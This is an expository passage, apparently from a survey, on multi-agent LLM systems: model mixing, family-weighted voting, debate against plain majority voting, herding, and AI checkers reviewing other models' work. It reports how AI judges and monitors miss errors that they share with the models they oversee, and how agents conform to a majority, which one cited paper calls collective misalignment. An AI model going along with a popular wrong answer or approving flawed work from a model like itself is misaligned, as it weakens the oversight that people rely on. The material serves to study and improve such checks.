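Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, ran nearly the same comparison and got the opposite result. Their system scored 65.7% when all six answers came from WizardLM, the best of the six models on this benchmark, and 59.1% when it used answers from all six models.

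The results conflict mainly because the two groups repeated different models. Wang and colleagues report 56.7% for a single model, the same score they report when Qwen1.5-110B supplied the answers. When WizardLM supplied all the answers instead, their system scored 63.8%, more than when it mixed six models, although they concluded that using different models consistently did better.

Li and colleagues also used tests with correct answers. They took three small models, one good at general knowledge, one at code and one at mathematics, and tried 13 mixes of six answers from them. In every subject, six answers from the best model for that subject beat all 13 mixes, but this approach requires knowing which model is best for each question. When they assumed that questions from the three subjects arrive unlabelled, the fair comparison was with six answers from the code model, which had the best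 average. Two mixes beat it, but only by 0.17 and 0.35 points, even though the researchers had set this test up to favour mixing.

They did find some benefit from diversity. Across about 70 teams per subject, a rise of one standard deviation in the members' average quality went with a gain of 2.6 to 4.7 points, and the same rise in diversity went with a gain of 1.4 to 2.8 points. In another test, they started with 30 answers from one model and then brought in a second model. A second model of similar accuracy raised the score by about 2 points, while one that was 5 points weaker lowered it by more than 1.5 points. Mixing models of similar accuracy did not always help, though. When they used the same two similar models to fill six places, three answers from each scored 70.7%, while six from the slightly better model scored 71.3%.

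Later work finds more benefit from mixing. Feng, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *MoCo*, compared 26 methods of combining models. With the number of participants fixed at eight, performance rose steadily as they moved from one model repeated eight times to eight different models. *Mixture-of-Models* (2026) reports a comparison closer to that of Li and colleagues, with the best model repeated under the same procedure, and attributes the gain to mixing. The value of mixing probably depends a lot on the procedure and on how close the models are in quality.

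I think the choice between mixing models and sampling one model repeatedly depends on what the designer knows in advance. If one model is clearly best for the task, repeated samples from it are hard to beat. A mix gives some protection against a bad pick when the best model varies from question to question, or when nobody has checked which is best.

### Voting by family

A team of different models may still include several from the same family, meaning models with a common architecture and training, and their shared errors then count several times. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) studied this with 17 models that answer questions about images. The models come from eight families, and five belong to one family, Qwen2.5-VL. The error correlation averaged 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. Bugaud calculates that the 17 models are worth 2.9 independent voters, while the formula for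 the effective number of votes gives fewer than two.

Bugaud's remedy is to have the models in each family vote on one answer, then have the families vote, with more accurate families getting more weight. Suppose four models from one family answer "blue" and one model from each of three other families answers "green". An ordinary vote returns "blue" by four to three, but a family vote with equal weights returns "green" by three to one.

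Bugaud tested family voting on 20,001 questions and highlights the 2.5% on which the best model was right and the ordinary vote was wrong. Family voting got 26% of these right, but the ordinary vote scores zero on them by definition, so no other rule could do worse. On the 48% of questions where the best model and the majority were both right and at least one model was wrong, family voting lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. This group is so much larger that the loss roughly cancels the gain.

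Differences in model quality are a problem here as well. Bugaud gave the stronger families still more weight, which gained 0.5 points on the same questions but lost 0.6 on a set that requires reading text in images. The large Qwen family is good at that task, and one of the small families was right less than half the time. A milder rule, which only partly discounts large families and favours those with a strong member, gained 0.2 to 0.3 points on all three of Bugaud's question sets.

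The largest gains came from a small program trained on questions with known answers. It scores each candidate answer by features such as how many models and model families support it and how accurate those models are. On one set it reached 66.5%, compared with 64.0% for the ordinary vote and 64.3% for the best single model. Knowing which models agree can therefore improve accuracy, but using that information well requires training data.

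### Why a different vendor is weak evidence

Buying models from different companies is the easiest way to get agents from different families, but those agents may still make similar errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives several reasons: companies train on overlapping public text, may build on the same base model or train on the outputs of a common "teacher" model, and test their products on the same benchmarks. The paper cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine models from several vendors, which found that at least 62% of the programs were insecure and that all nine models made broadly the same mistakes.

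The pair of models from Google and Writer is an extreme case. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that both models were wrong on about 22% of all questions. When both were wrong, they almost always gave the same answer, so a team of the two would have been unanimously wrong on nearly all of those questions.

Models from different companies can also consistently give the same wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models from Anthropic on 46 graduate-level science questions, six of which all four got wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong option, each also tended to repeat it from run to run, so a user who reran one model or checked it against the other would often have missed the error. The comparison included only 12 shared errors, too few to rule out chance.

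Models from the same company agree on wrong answers more often than models from different companies do, but a designer can't tell from the vendors alone how much a given pair will differ. Ghanem argues for measuring independence on the actual pair, and again whenever either model changes.

The benefit of mixing models from different vendors can depend heavily on which models are paired. In tests by Nogueira and colleagues, teams of five programs drawn from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved 69% of the gain possible if their errors were independent. Teams drawn from Ministral 3 and Qwen2.5-Coder did worse than their average member.

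## Whether agents correct each other by debating

Debate might help a team settle on a correct answer that only a few agents gave at first, because agents read each other's reasons before voting. A vote alone would reject that answer. Debate helps only if agents move towards correct answers more often than towards wrong ones, and do so on questions where the majority was wrong. In most tests so far, agents have moved towards correct answers more often, but not by enough for debate to beat a vote alone.

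### One debate, step by step

Suppose a shop raises a price by 20% and later cuts it by 20%, and five agents have to work out the overall change. Each agent first answers separately and gives its reasons. Three answer that the price is back where it started. The other two calculate that a price of 100 rises to 120 and then falls to 96, so they answer that it has fallen by 4%. The software then copies all five replies into every agent's context and asks each agent for a revised answer. An agent from the majority may follow the calculation and switch, or an agent from the minority may switch because more agents gave the other answer. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds, and then the team takes a majority vote on the latest answers. One agent switching from the wrong answer to the right one is enough to correct the team if the others keep their answers.

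Du and colleagues introduced this debate procedure in 2023. According to the survey *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023), they used copies of one model, which settled on a shared answer over several rounds and did better than a model correcting its own work. But Smit and colleagues found in 2024 that debate did not consistently beat a single agent, and *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites several later studies with the same result.

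Designs differ in who reads whom and in how the debate ends. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, finds that most teams decide by a majority vote, by a judge or by continuing until nobody objects, and that almost all of them cap the number of rounds. (Researchers also use "debate" for a different procedure, in which two agents argue opposite sides and a judge picks the winner, as in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024).)

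### The vote before the debate and the vote after it

Agents in a debate first answer separately, so we can count their votes before any of them reads another's reply. If that early vote is as accurate as the final one, the discussion did not improve accuracy.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, made this comparison with teams of five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions: arithmetic, school-level maths, medicine, formal logic, two tests of common sense, and a test of which of two chatbot replies people prefer. They tried three debate arrangements: every agent read all the other agents' replies, each agent read only some of them, or a central agent merged the replies after each round. The table gives the average share of correct answers, using the best of the three arrangements for each length of debate.

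| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.7205 | 0.6203 |
| Debate, two rounds | 0.7377 | 0.6990 |
| Debate, five rounds | 0.7160 | 0.6761 |
| Vote without debate | 0.7691 | 0.7242 |

Short debates did better than a single agent, but the plain vote did better than debate, and longer debates did worse than short ones. The arrangement with a central agent scored below a single agent for both models.

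For Qwen, debate's whole deficit comes from the arithmetic questions, where the plain vote got 99% right and the vote after two rounds of debate got only 76%. On the other six sets, the best debate averaged 73.4% and the plain vote 73.2%. Llama's results are stronger evidence against debate, since the plain vote beat the best debate on six of the seven sets.

Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison with a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. Debate scored 94.0% on school maths and the plain vote 94.3%, and the two tied on a test of common sense. The researchers also gave the small Qwen agents different personas. On maths questions, where the personas included a mathematician, a lawyer and an economist, the plain vote still scored higher, at 93.7% against 89.0% for debate. On medical questions, where they included a doctor and a psychologist, debate scored 84.2% and the plain vote 82.4%. This is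 the clearest hint in their results that roles can help a discussion, though the gap is small and comes from one set of questions.

### Why debate can leave accuracy where it was

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a model of how an agent updates its opinion. The agent keeps a count for each possible answer. If the counts are 3 for the correct answer and 2 for a wrong one, it gives the correct answer with probability 3/5. Formally, the counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, from which the agent draws its answer probabilities before it replies. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's count for every reply it has read that gave that answer, including its own.

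If three agents all start with counts of 3 and 2, each is right 60% of the time, and after one round all three have read the same replies.

| Correct replies | Probability | New counts | New chance of answering correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 3 and 5 | 37.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4 and 4 | 50% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5 and 3 | 62.5% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 6 and 2 | 75% |

The average of the last column, weighted by the probabilities, is exactly 60%. Some debates strengthen the belief in the correct answer and others weaken it, and the two effects cancel.

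The cancellation holds for any counts. Let an agent's counts add up to *A*, let *p* be its chance of answering correctly, and suppose it reads *n* replies from agents whose average chance is *q*. It expects *nq* correct replies, so its expected chance after the round is

(*Ap* + *nq*)/(*A* + *n*).

If *q* equals *p*, this is *p*. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game.

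If *q* differs from *p*, the agent moves towards its peers, so weak agents improve and strong ones get worse. When all agents read each other and start with the same total count, these changes also cancel out, so the team's average doesn't change.

Debate can even make the vote less accurate. In the example with three agents, a vote on the first replies is right 64.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% after one round of debate and 63.9% after two. Each agent is still right 60% of the time, but the agents now share a belief, which makes their errors more correlated. Qwen's loss on the arithmetic questions is far too large for this effect alone to explain, so its agents were probably also talking each other out of correct answers.

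The argument assumes that an agent's peers are on average as likely to be right as the agent itself, and that each reply counts equally, whatever its quality. The first assumption is natural for copies of one model. The second is much more questionable because it ignores the reasons agents give, and supporters of debate believe an agent can tell a sound calculation from a careless one. The theorem therefore shows what happens if agents only count replies. As evidence that real agents behave this way, Choi and colleagues report that the average accuracy of individual agents stayed nearly flat from round to round.

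### The opposing theorem

In 2025, Hu and colleagues proved that debate can beat a majority vote. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, set their result beside that of Choi and colleagues. In Hu and colleagues' model, a hidden concept, roughly an understanding of the question, determines what each agent writes. An agent that reads the replies updates its belief in each concept by Bayes' rule:

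probability of a concept ∝ its probability before reading × the product, over all replies, of how likely that reply is under the concept.

In the shop price example, suppose the reply that works through 100, 120 and 96 is nine times as likely to come from a correct understanding as from the mistaken one. Two other replies merely assert that the changes cancel out, and each is twice as likely to come from the mistaken understanding. An agent that started undecided would then favour the correct understanding by 9 to 4 (2 × 2), a probability of 69%. If it had only counted replies, it would have favoured the mistaken one by two to one.

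The theorems differ in whether they assume that a reply's influence depends on how well it fits the truth. Hu and colleagues require at least one "correct seed", an opening reply that fits the true concept better than it fits any other. They first show that a correct seed raises the expected accuracy of the next round compared with a debate that has no seed, but this result doesn't compare debate with voting. The result that debate beats the opening vote needs further conditions and can't hold in general, because a wrong reply may be just as convincing as the correct one.

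### Whether correct answers persuade more than wrong ones

The two theorems differ on a measurable question: whether an agent with a wrong answer is more likely to switch than an agent with the correct answer when the two debate.

Hao and colleagues designed the most careful test. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 hard multiple-choice questions and disagreed on about a fifth of them. Each agent then answered the disputed questions again under three separate conditions. In the first it reconsidered with nothing new to read, in the second it saw the other agents' answers, and in the third it also saw their reasoning. In the first condition, 37% of answers changed. If a study only compared answers before and after a debate, all those changes would be wrongly attributed to persuasion.

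That left 3,277 answers that agents kept when they reconsidered alone. Of these, 1,466 were correct, and agents abandoned 295 of them (20%) for a wrong answer after seeing their peers' answers. The other 1,811 were wrong. In 920 of those cases, at least one peer had the correct answer, and the agent switched to it 349 times (38%). Part of the difference between these two rates arises because the agents had different numbers of peers who agreed with them. When Hao and colleagues adjusted for this, the rate was 33% for adopting an available correct answer and about 24% for giving up a correct answer for a wrong one.

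So the correct answer does have an advantage, contrary to the neutral model, but the advantage doesn't seem to come from the arguments. When agents also saw their peers' reasoning, the two rates rose to 40% and 32%, so the gap stayed at about eight points. The reasoning made agents more willing to switch but no better at choosing when to. Another 487 agents kept their answer when they saw only their peers' answers, and switched when they also saw the reasoning. Of these, 146 moved from a wrong answer to the correct one, 166 moved from the correct answer to a wrong one, and the rest moved from one wrong answer to another.

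The number of peers who gave an answer mattered far more than whether it was correct. In a separate experiment, Hao and colleagues used the answer key to control how many of an agent's four peers were right. The agent ended up right 5.6% of the time with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. A lone agent with the correct answer therefore rarely persuades a peer, even though this is the case in which a vote fails and debate should be most useful.

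Reading peers' reasoning improved the average agent's accuracy more than reconsidering alone did, but it didn't improve the majority vote any further. On the disputed questions, the average agent was right 42.2% of the time after reconsidering alone and 45.9% after reading its peers' reasoning. Across all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time in both cases, up from 76.22% before the second round. Compared with reconsidering alone, debate corrected the majority answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on 107 others. Average accuracy can rise without changing the vote because some agents switch to a correct answer that the majority already holds.

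Some of these rates depend heavily on the model. When asked to reconsider alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. There were at least as many corrections as harmful switches in all eight combinations of model and question set, but only the main experiment was large enough to establish the difference clearly. A second study, *The Cost Of Consensus* (2026), also supports reconsidering alone. In teams of ten copies of small models, isolated self-correction did better than debate.

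*Physics of Agents* (Zou, 2026) gives more support to debate. It studied over 10,000 groups of agents that exchanged messages and revised their opinions. Discussion made the groups more accurate on maths questions, and agents with the correct answer had the most influence. Persuasion may work best in maths because a reader can check a calculation line by line. On political statements, where agents had nothing comparable to check, discussion often moved the groups to the political right.

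Debate between different models might also help more than debate between copies. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) paired different models on questions about social norms and let a larger model act as judge when needed. After one exchange, the agents were more accurate than the same models answering alone in 19 of 21 settings. The comparison with self-reflection is less favourable. The judge's final answers beat it in 20 settings, but both debaters beat it in only nine, so much of the team's advantage there may have come from the judge. (Two agents can't form a majority when they disagree, so this design has no plain vote to beat.)

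### Herding

If agents are swayed more by how many peers hold an answer than by the reasons for it, a team can settle on an answer mainly because it became popular early. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, describes models that did very well on a simple visual test when working alone but gave wrong answers once they could see their peers' answers. Psychologists found the same effect in people seventy years ago.

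In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied how such an effect builds up in a large group. They adapted an experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs and could see how often others had downloaded each one. In their version, agents picked four of 48 titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. Some agents worked alone. Others acted one after another in groups of 720 and saw how many recommendations each song already had. For each of 13 models, the researchers ran 16 such groups from the same starting point, which let them see how much chance alone could affect the outcome.

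The counts changed the outcome for every model. When agents saw the counts next to titles in random order, their recommendations differed from those of agents working alone by about nine times as much, on average, as in the human experiment. When the list also put popular songs first, the difference was about four times as large as in the human experiment. These multiples are rough because people heard the songs, while agents only read the lyrics. For all 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices from the ranked list predicted a song's later success better than its popularity among independent agents did.

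There is no correct choice of song, and these agents saw no arguments, so the experiment measures only how much the counts influenced them. Hashemi and colleagues' agents also lacked a protection that ordinary debate has, because they saw the counts before they formed any opinion. Agents in a debate first answer separately, so each has its own opinion to defend and the team has a record of what its members thought before they influenced each other.

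Stronger models herded less. Models that reason before answering strayed less than half as far from independent judgment as the others did, and with the ranked list, OpenAI's GPT-5 came close to the human level. Most of the experiments on debate used small or older models, so their results may overstate how easily current agents give in to a majority.

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on a hundred pairs of opposing opinions. They found that an agent's tendency to follow the majority competes with a built-in bias towards particular positions. If all agents share that bias, both push them towards the same position. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Inverse-Wisdom Law*, report a similar problem in teams dominated by related models, where adding agents made wrong conclusions more stable without making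 correct ones more likely.

Letting each agent read only a few others may not prevent herding. In the mathematical model in *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents that take in only a small part of what others write still herd, and the group's conclusion then rests on a limited number of independent opinions, however many agents join. Taking in more removes this limit, but only if every link runs both ways and all agents have the same number of links.

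### Giving correct answers more weight

If debate is neutral because every reply counts the same, a designer can try to make correct replies count for more. Choi and colleagues first tested how much this could achieve in principle by using the answer key to freeze an agent's answer as soon as it was correct, while agents with wrong answers kept revising. After five rounds in which all agents read each other's replies, Qwen averaged 0.83, against 0.71 in ordinary debate. This result overstates the benefit of debate, because even an agent that guessed repeatedly would improve if someone stopped it at its first correct guess.

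Choi and colleagues tested versions of debate that used the majority answer in place of an answer key. In one, an agent kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. In another, each agent adopted the majority answer with a probability of 30%. Both beat ordinary debate, with averages of up to 0.763, but neither reached the plain vote's 0.769, and their gains mostly made up for what debate had lost.

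Confidence is a better signal if agents are more confident when they are right. In the example with three agents, if a correct reply adds two counts and a wrong one still adds one, the expected chance of a correct answer rises from 60% to 66% in one round. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* that if more confident replies are more often correct, and agents weight replies by confidence, the expected belief in the correct answer rises from round to round.

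Language models tend to be overconfident, so Zhu and colleagues trained them to report their confidence accurately. Each agent rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 10, and the training rewarded correct answers and ratings that matched whether the answer was correct. The researchers also gave the debates more diverse starting answers. With both changes, small Qwen and Llama models beat a plain vote by about 2.5 points on average across eight question sets. Some of that gain may come from the training itself, because the plain vote used untrained agents. A fairer comparison is with agents that had the same kind of starting answers and learned to combine replies without a reward for accurate confidence. Compared with those agents, the confidence reward added about 2 points for Qwen and 1.3 for Llama.

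**More diverse starting answers** make it more likely that at least one agent starts with the correct answer. Zhu and colleagues sampled ten answers and kept a set of five with as many different answers as possible. The share of questions with at least one correct starting answer rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama.

The selection also discards useful evidence. Suppose seven of the ten samples give the correct answer and the other three give three different wrong ones. The five that remain include all three wrong answers and only two correct ones, so the correct answer's clear majority shrinks to a narrow lead. Zhu and colleagues' proof that diversity helps assumes that a debate's chance of success never falls as the number of different answers grows, and this example casts doubt on that assumption. In their tests without extra training, diverse starts beat the plain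 vote by about one point on average, but on the broadest set, which covers 57 subjects, they scored more than two points below the vote for both models.

**Debating only when needed** avoids many harmful changes of answer and saves most of the computation. The simplest rule is to skip the discussion when the agents' first answers all agree. Under this rule, Hao and colleagues' team of agents would have skipped it on about four-fifths of the questions. Yoa and colleagues start with one agent, the leader, and check the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its final answer. If these indicate little uncertainty, the leader's answer stands. Otherwise another agent criticises it, and the leader revises. If the answer is still too uncertain, a supporting agent and sometimes an expert join in, one at a time.

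On 500 competition maths problems with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, this selective method got 87.2% right, compared with 80.0% for a single agent, 86.4% for a vote among seven and 74.8% for an ordinary debate among three. It beat the vote by only four problems, but it used about a fifth of the vote's tokens and less than a tenth of the debate's. Ordinary debate did better with GPT-4.1-mini on a harder set of problems, where it scored 86.4%, compared with 84.7% for the vote and 86.6% for the selective method.

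Selective debate can correct an error only if the leader is uncertain about its answer. In Yoa and colleagues' data from the 500 problems, 14.5% of the answers in which every token had a probability of at least 0.99 were wrong, and no other agent would have reviewed them.

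## When one agent checks another's work

A checker can review every answer, including the confident ones that selective debate skips. But checkers accept some wrong answers and reject some correct ones.

### A checker's two error rates

Suppose an agent gets 200 of 1,000 answers wrong, and a checker misses 30% of the errors and rejects 10% of the right answers. The checker accepts 60 wrong answers and 720 right ones, so 7.7% of the accepted answers are wrong, compared with 20% before checking.

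If the checker shares the writer's blind spots and misses 70% of the errors, it accepts 140 wrong answers along with the same 720 right ones. In that case, 16.3% of the accepted answers are wrong.

The effect is easiest to see in odds. If *m* is the share of wrong work that the checker accepts and *f* is the share of right work that it rejects, then

odds of an error after checking = odds before checking × *m*/(1 − *f*).

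The writer's odds of an error are 200 to 800, or 0.25. Among the work a checker accepts, these odds are multiplied by the share of wrong work it accepts divided by the share of right work it accepts. The better checker reduces the odds to a third (0.3/0.9) of their original value, and the one with shared blind spots reduces them only to 0.78 of it. A checker that accepts wrong and right work equally often leaves the odds unchanged, however much it rejects.

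The benefit of also requiring a second checker's approval depends on whether the two checkers miss the same errors. An independent checker with the same error rates divides the odds of error by three again. An identical checker makes the same decisions as the first, so it uses more compute without catching more errors.

| Checking | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Errors among accepted answers |
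|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0 | 20% |
| One checker that misses 30% of errors | 60 | 80 | 7.7% |
| One checker that misses 70% of errors | 140 | 80 | 16.3% |
| Two independent checkers that each miss 30% | 18 | 152 | 2.7% |
| Two identical checkers that each miss 30% | 60 | 80 | 7.7% |

The second independent checker stops 42 more errors but also rejects 72 more right answers. Redoing those answers uses tokens, and the writer may respond to an objection by replacing a right answer with a wrong one. False alarms also make up a larger share of rejections as writers improve. If the writer were wrong only 2% of the time, the first checker would reject 14 wrong answers and 98 right ones, so seven of every eight rejections would be mistaken.

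Sending rejected work back also gives errors more chances to get through. Suppose the writer can't solve a question and submits a different wrong answer each time. If the checker has a 30% chance of missing each one, the chance that it accepts one within five attempts is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). Limiting the number of attempts therefore protects accuracy as well as saving tokens, provided that the team reports a failure at the limit instead of returning its last answer.

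### When checking is easier than producing

Checking is easiest when an answer comes with evidence the checker can confirm without repeating the whole task. In the accounts example, the writer may have to read the entire annual report to find the write-down, while a checker need only open the note the writer cites and compare the figures. Designers can make checking easier by asking for page references, intermediate results or a formal proof.

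It's much harder to check that nothing is missing than to check that a statement is true. To confirm that no other charge reduced the company's profit, the checker has to read the whole report, as the writer did, and can overlook the same things. Checkers should therefore be better at catching false statements than omissions.

How many errors a checker shares with the writer also depends on what kind of checker it is. From least to most independent, the main options are:

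- **The same model in a fresh context.** It can catch a slip such as a dropped digit, but it has the same gaps in its knowledge as the writer.
- **A different model.** It may know things the writer doesn't, though even models from different companies share many errors.
- **A model with tools or sources.** It can run a calculation or open the filing, so its verdict doesn't rest only on what it learned in training. It can still repeat the writer's error if it searches the same incomplete sources. (This is what misled all three of Kota's models about who would host *Saturday Night Live*.)
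- **A test suite or proof checker.** These are ordinary programs that apply fixed rules, so they have no mistaken beliefs in common with the writer. But tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to include. All 48 missile-launch programs that Ron and colleagues studied had passed a screening test, and many still failed on later inputs. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't tell whether the statement matches the original question.

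This order can change with the details. For example, a test suite loses much of its independence if the agent that wrote the code also wrote the tests, because a misunderstanding of the task will then appear in both.

### Judges and the models they resemble

A different model is often the only practical checker, so it matters how much its verdicts depend on its similarity to the writer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of similarity to study this. The measure, called CAPA, starts from how often two models would choose the same option on multiple-choice questions, given the probability that each assigns to each option. It then adjusts for the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy:

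CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Two unrelated models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions would both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong option 1.3% of the time, so they would agree 65.3% of the time by chance. If two models with that accuracy agree 80% of the time, their CAPA is 0.42. A CAPA of 0 means that two models agree no more than unrelated models would.

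Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions were right. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges and also deserve higher scores. With accuracy held constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained statistically significant for all nine.

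One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in its own family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. If accuracy was about the same on the free-text version, the judge missed at least 51% of the small Qwen model's wrong answers (30 of every 59) and 33% of the Llama model's (16 of every 49), even if it accepted every right answer.

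Goel and colleagues call this "affinity bias", after recruiters' tendency to favour candidates like themselves. A simpler explanation is that a wrong answer looks right to a judge that would have given the same answer. Either way, a judge isn't independent just because it is a different model from the one it judges. The researchers acknowledge that their results don't establish cause, since nobody has a good way to make one model less similar to another without also making it less capable.

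They also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. The trend appeared on both question sets, and harder questions explained little of it. These models are older than today's best, but if the trend has continued, a stronger checker will catch more errors overall while sharing more of the errors the writer still makes.

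### How many approvals to require

A team with several checkers has to decide how many must approve an answer. In the example with two independent checkers, requiring both to approve accepts 18 wrong answers and rejects 152 right ones. Requiring one approval accepts 102 wrong answers and rejects 8 right ones. With these rates, requiring both approvals is better if accepting a wrong answer is more than about 1.7 times as bad as rejecting a right one.

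Shared errors change this choice because they limit how much an extra approval can help. Suppose five checkers each approve 90% of right answers. One in five wrong answers has a flaw that none of them can detect, so all five approve it. Each checker has an independent 10% chance of approving any other wrong answer. Overall, each checker misses 28% of errors (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), and a designer who knew only that figure might assume that the five miss errors independently. The table again uses 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones.

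| Approvals required | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted, if misses were independent | Wrong answers actually accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 7 | 28 | 41 |
| 4 of 5 | 65 | 5 | 40 |
| 5 of 5 | 328 | 0.3 | 40 |

If accepting a wrong answer is five times as bad as rejecting a right one, a designer who assumes that checkers err independently will require four approvals. Three would be better, because requiring a fourth stops only about one more wrong answer and rejects 58 more right ones.

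In this example, a unanimous vote is also weaker evidence that an answer is right than a vote of four to one. About 8% of the answers that all five checkers approve are wrong, compared with almost none of the answers that draw a single objection. The objection shows that the answer probably doesn't have the flaw that no checker can see. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* proves that this can happen when checkers' votes are more correlated on bad work than on good work.

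The same paper measures how much these effects matter in practice, using 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks: judging whether evidence supports a claim, whether a solution to a maths problem is correct, whether a program works, and whether an answer is true or a common misconception. The researchers knew the right verdict in every case, partly because they had planted errors in half of the maths solutions and in 157 of the 357 programs.

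They assume that a score lies behind each yes-or-no vote, and they estimated the correlation between these scores, which is higher than the correlation between the votes. The median correlation was 1.00 for repeated runs of one model, and a majority of three runs did almost no better than one run. The average was about 0.6 for downloadable models from different families. This supports ranking a different model above a copy as a second checker. At a correlation of 0.6, the second checker in the first example would reduce errors from 7.7% to only about 4.9%, compared with 2.7% if it were independent.

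To compare rules, the researchers defined a committee's loss as

share of good work rejected + κ × share of bad work accepted,

where κ is the odds that a piece of work is bad, multiplied by how many times more it costs to accept bad work than to reject good work. If one answer in five is wrong and accepting a wrong one costs five times as much, κ is 0.25 × 5 = 1.25. They tried values from 0.25 to 4, chose the number of approvals using half of the cases, and measured the loss on the other half.

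| How the committee chose the number of approvals | Average loss (× 100) |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| Lowest expected loss, assuming independent errors | 52.50 |
| Lowest expected loss, using the measured correlations | 50.77 |

Most of the improvement came from taking costs into account, which any team can do once it has estimated each checker's two error rates. Using the correlations changed the chosen number of approvals in 41% of cases but reduced the loss by only another 1.73 points. Using them also requires a set of cases with known verdicts. The second half of the cases came from the same four tasks as the first, so the gain could be smaller on unfamiliar work.

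### Checking only where the reasoning splits

A checker can also replace a team's final vote by choosing among the agents' answers. In the simplest version, the checker reads all the agents' reasoning and picks an answer. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, give the checker a narrower task. Software splits each agent's reasoning into steps and merges steps that mean the same thing, producing a tree that branches wherever the agents diverge. At each branch, the checker sees the steps the agents share and the next few steps on each side, and chooses the side with better support.

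Five agents work out the final price when a shop raises a price of 100 by 20% and then cuts it by 20%. All five get 120 after the increase. Three then subtract 20 and get 100, while two subtract 24 and get 96. The checker only has to decide whether 20% of 120 is 20 or 24, instead of comparing five full solutions, and the answer doesn't depend on how many agents chose each figure.

Models tend to favour the more popular branch, so Yang and colleagues trained the checker on examples with known answers, including some where the majority was wrong. Across four team designs and four question sets, the method scored about 3.2 percentage points higher on average than a majority vote. A checker that read the full reasoning did slightly worse than the vote in three of the four designs.

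Results on school-level maths problems explain the difference. The table separates problems where the majority was right from those where the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right.

| Method | Correct when the majority was right | Correct when only a minority was right |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% |
| Checker reads all the reasoning | 89.6% | 6.7% |
| Checker solves the problem again | 76.9% | 34.7% |
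| Checker compares the branches | 97.3% | 65.4% |

Any method that overrules majorities will sometimes overrule a correct one. The checker that read everything overruled about 10% of the correct majorities and accepted 7% of the correct minorities, so it would beat a majority vote only if correct minorities were more common than correct majorities. The checker that compared branches overruled under 3% and accepted 65%, so it beats a vote if there is at least one correct minority for every 24 correct majorities. Part of this advantage may come from the checker's training rather than from comparing branches.

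Comparing branches was also cheaper. It took an average of 973 tokens per problem to choose an answer, compared with 1,762 for reading all the reasoning and 2,046 for solving the problem again. (A vote needs no further tokens at all.)

The gains shrink as the agents get better. On school maths, the method added 3.3 to 4.1 points for teams built from a small Llama model, but only 0.4 to 0.7 points for teams built from a stronger Qwen model that already scored above 92%. Yang and colleagues note that the method also can't help when every agent follows the same wrong reasoning, because the tree then has no branch for the checker to examine.

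### Work without a checkable answer

When nobody can establish the right verdict, researchers can't measure a checker's two error rates directly, only how often it agrees with experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) did this for AI safety research proposals by having models predict which of two proposals an experienced researcher preferred. On 92 pairs, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

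Even the experts often disagreed. Baig and colleagues had ten researchers score 135 proposals written by another Claude model, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of others only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement reached 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after a discussion. The benchmark uses only these confident preferences, and only where the researcher scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale, so the 77% figure describes unusually clear cases.

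The other models scored between about 41% and the mid-50s, which guessing could produce on so few pairs. More time to reason raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60% but did not consistently help the others.

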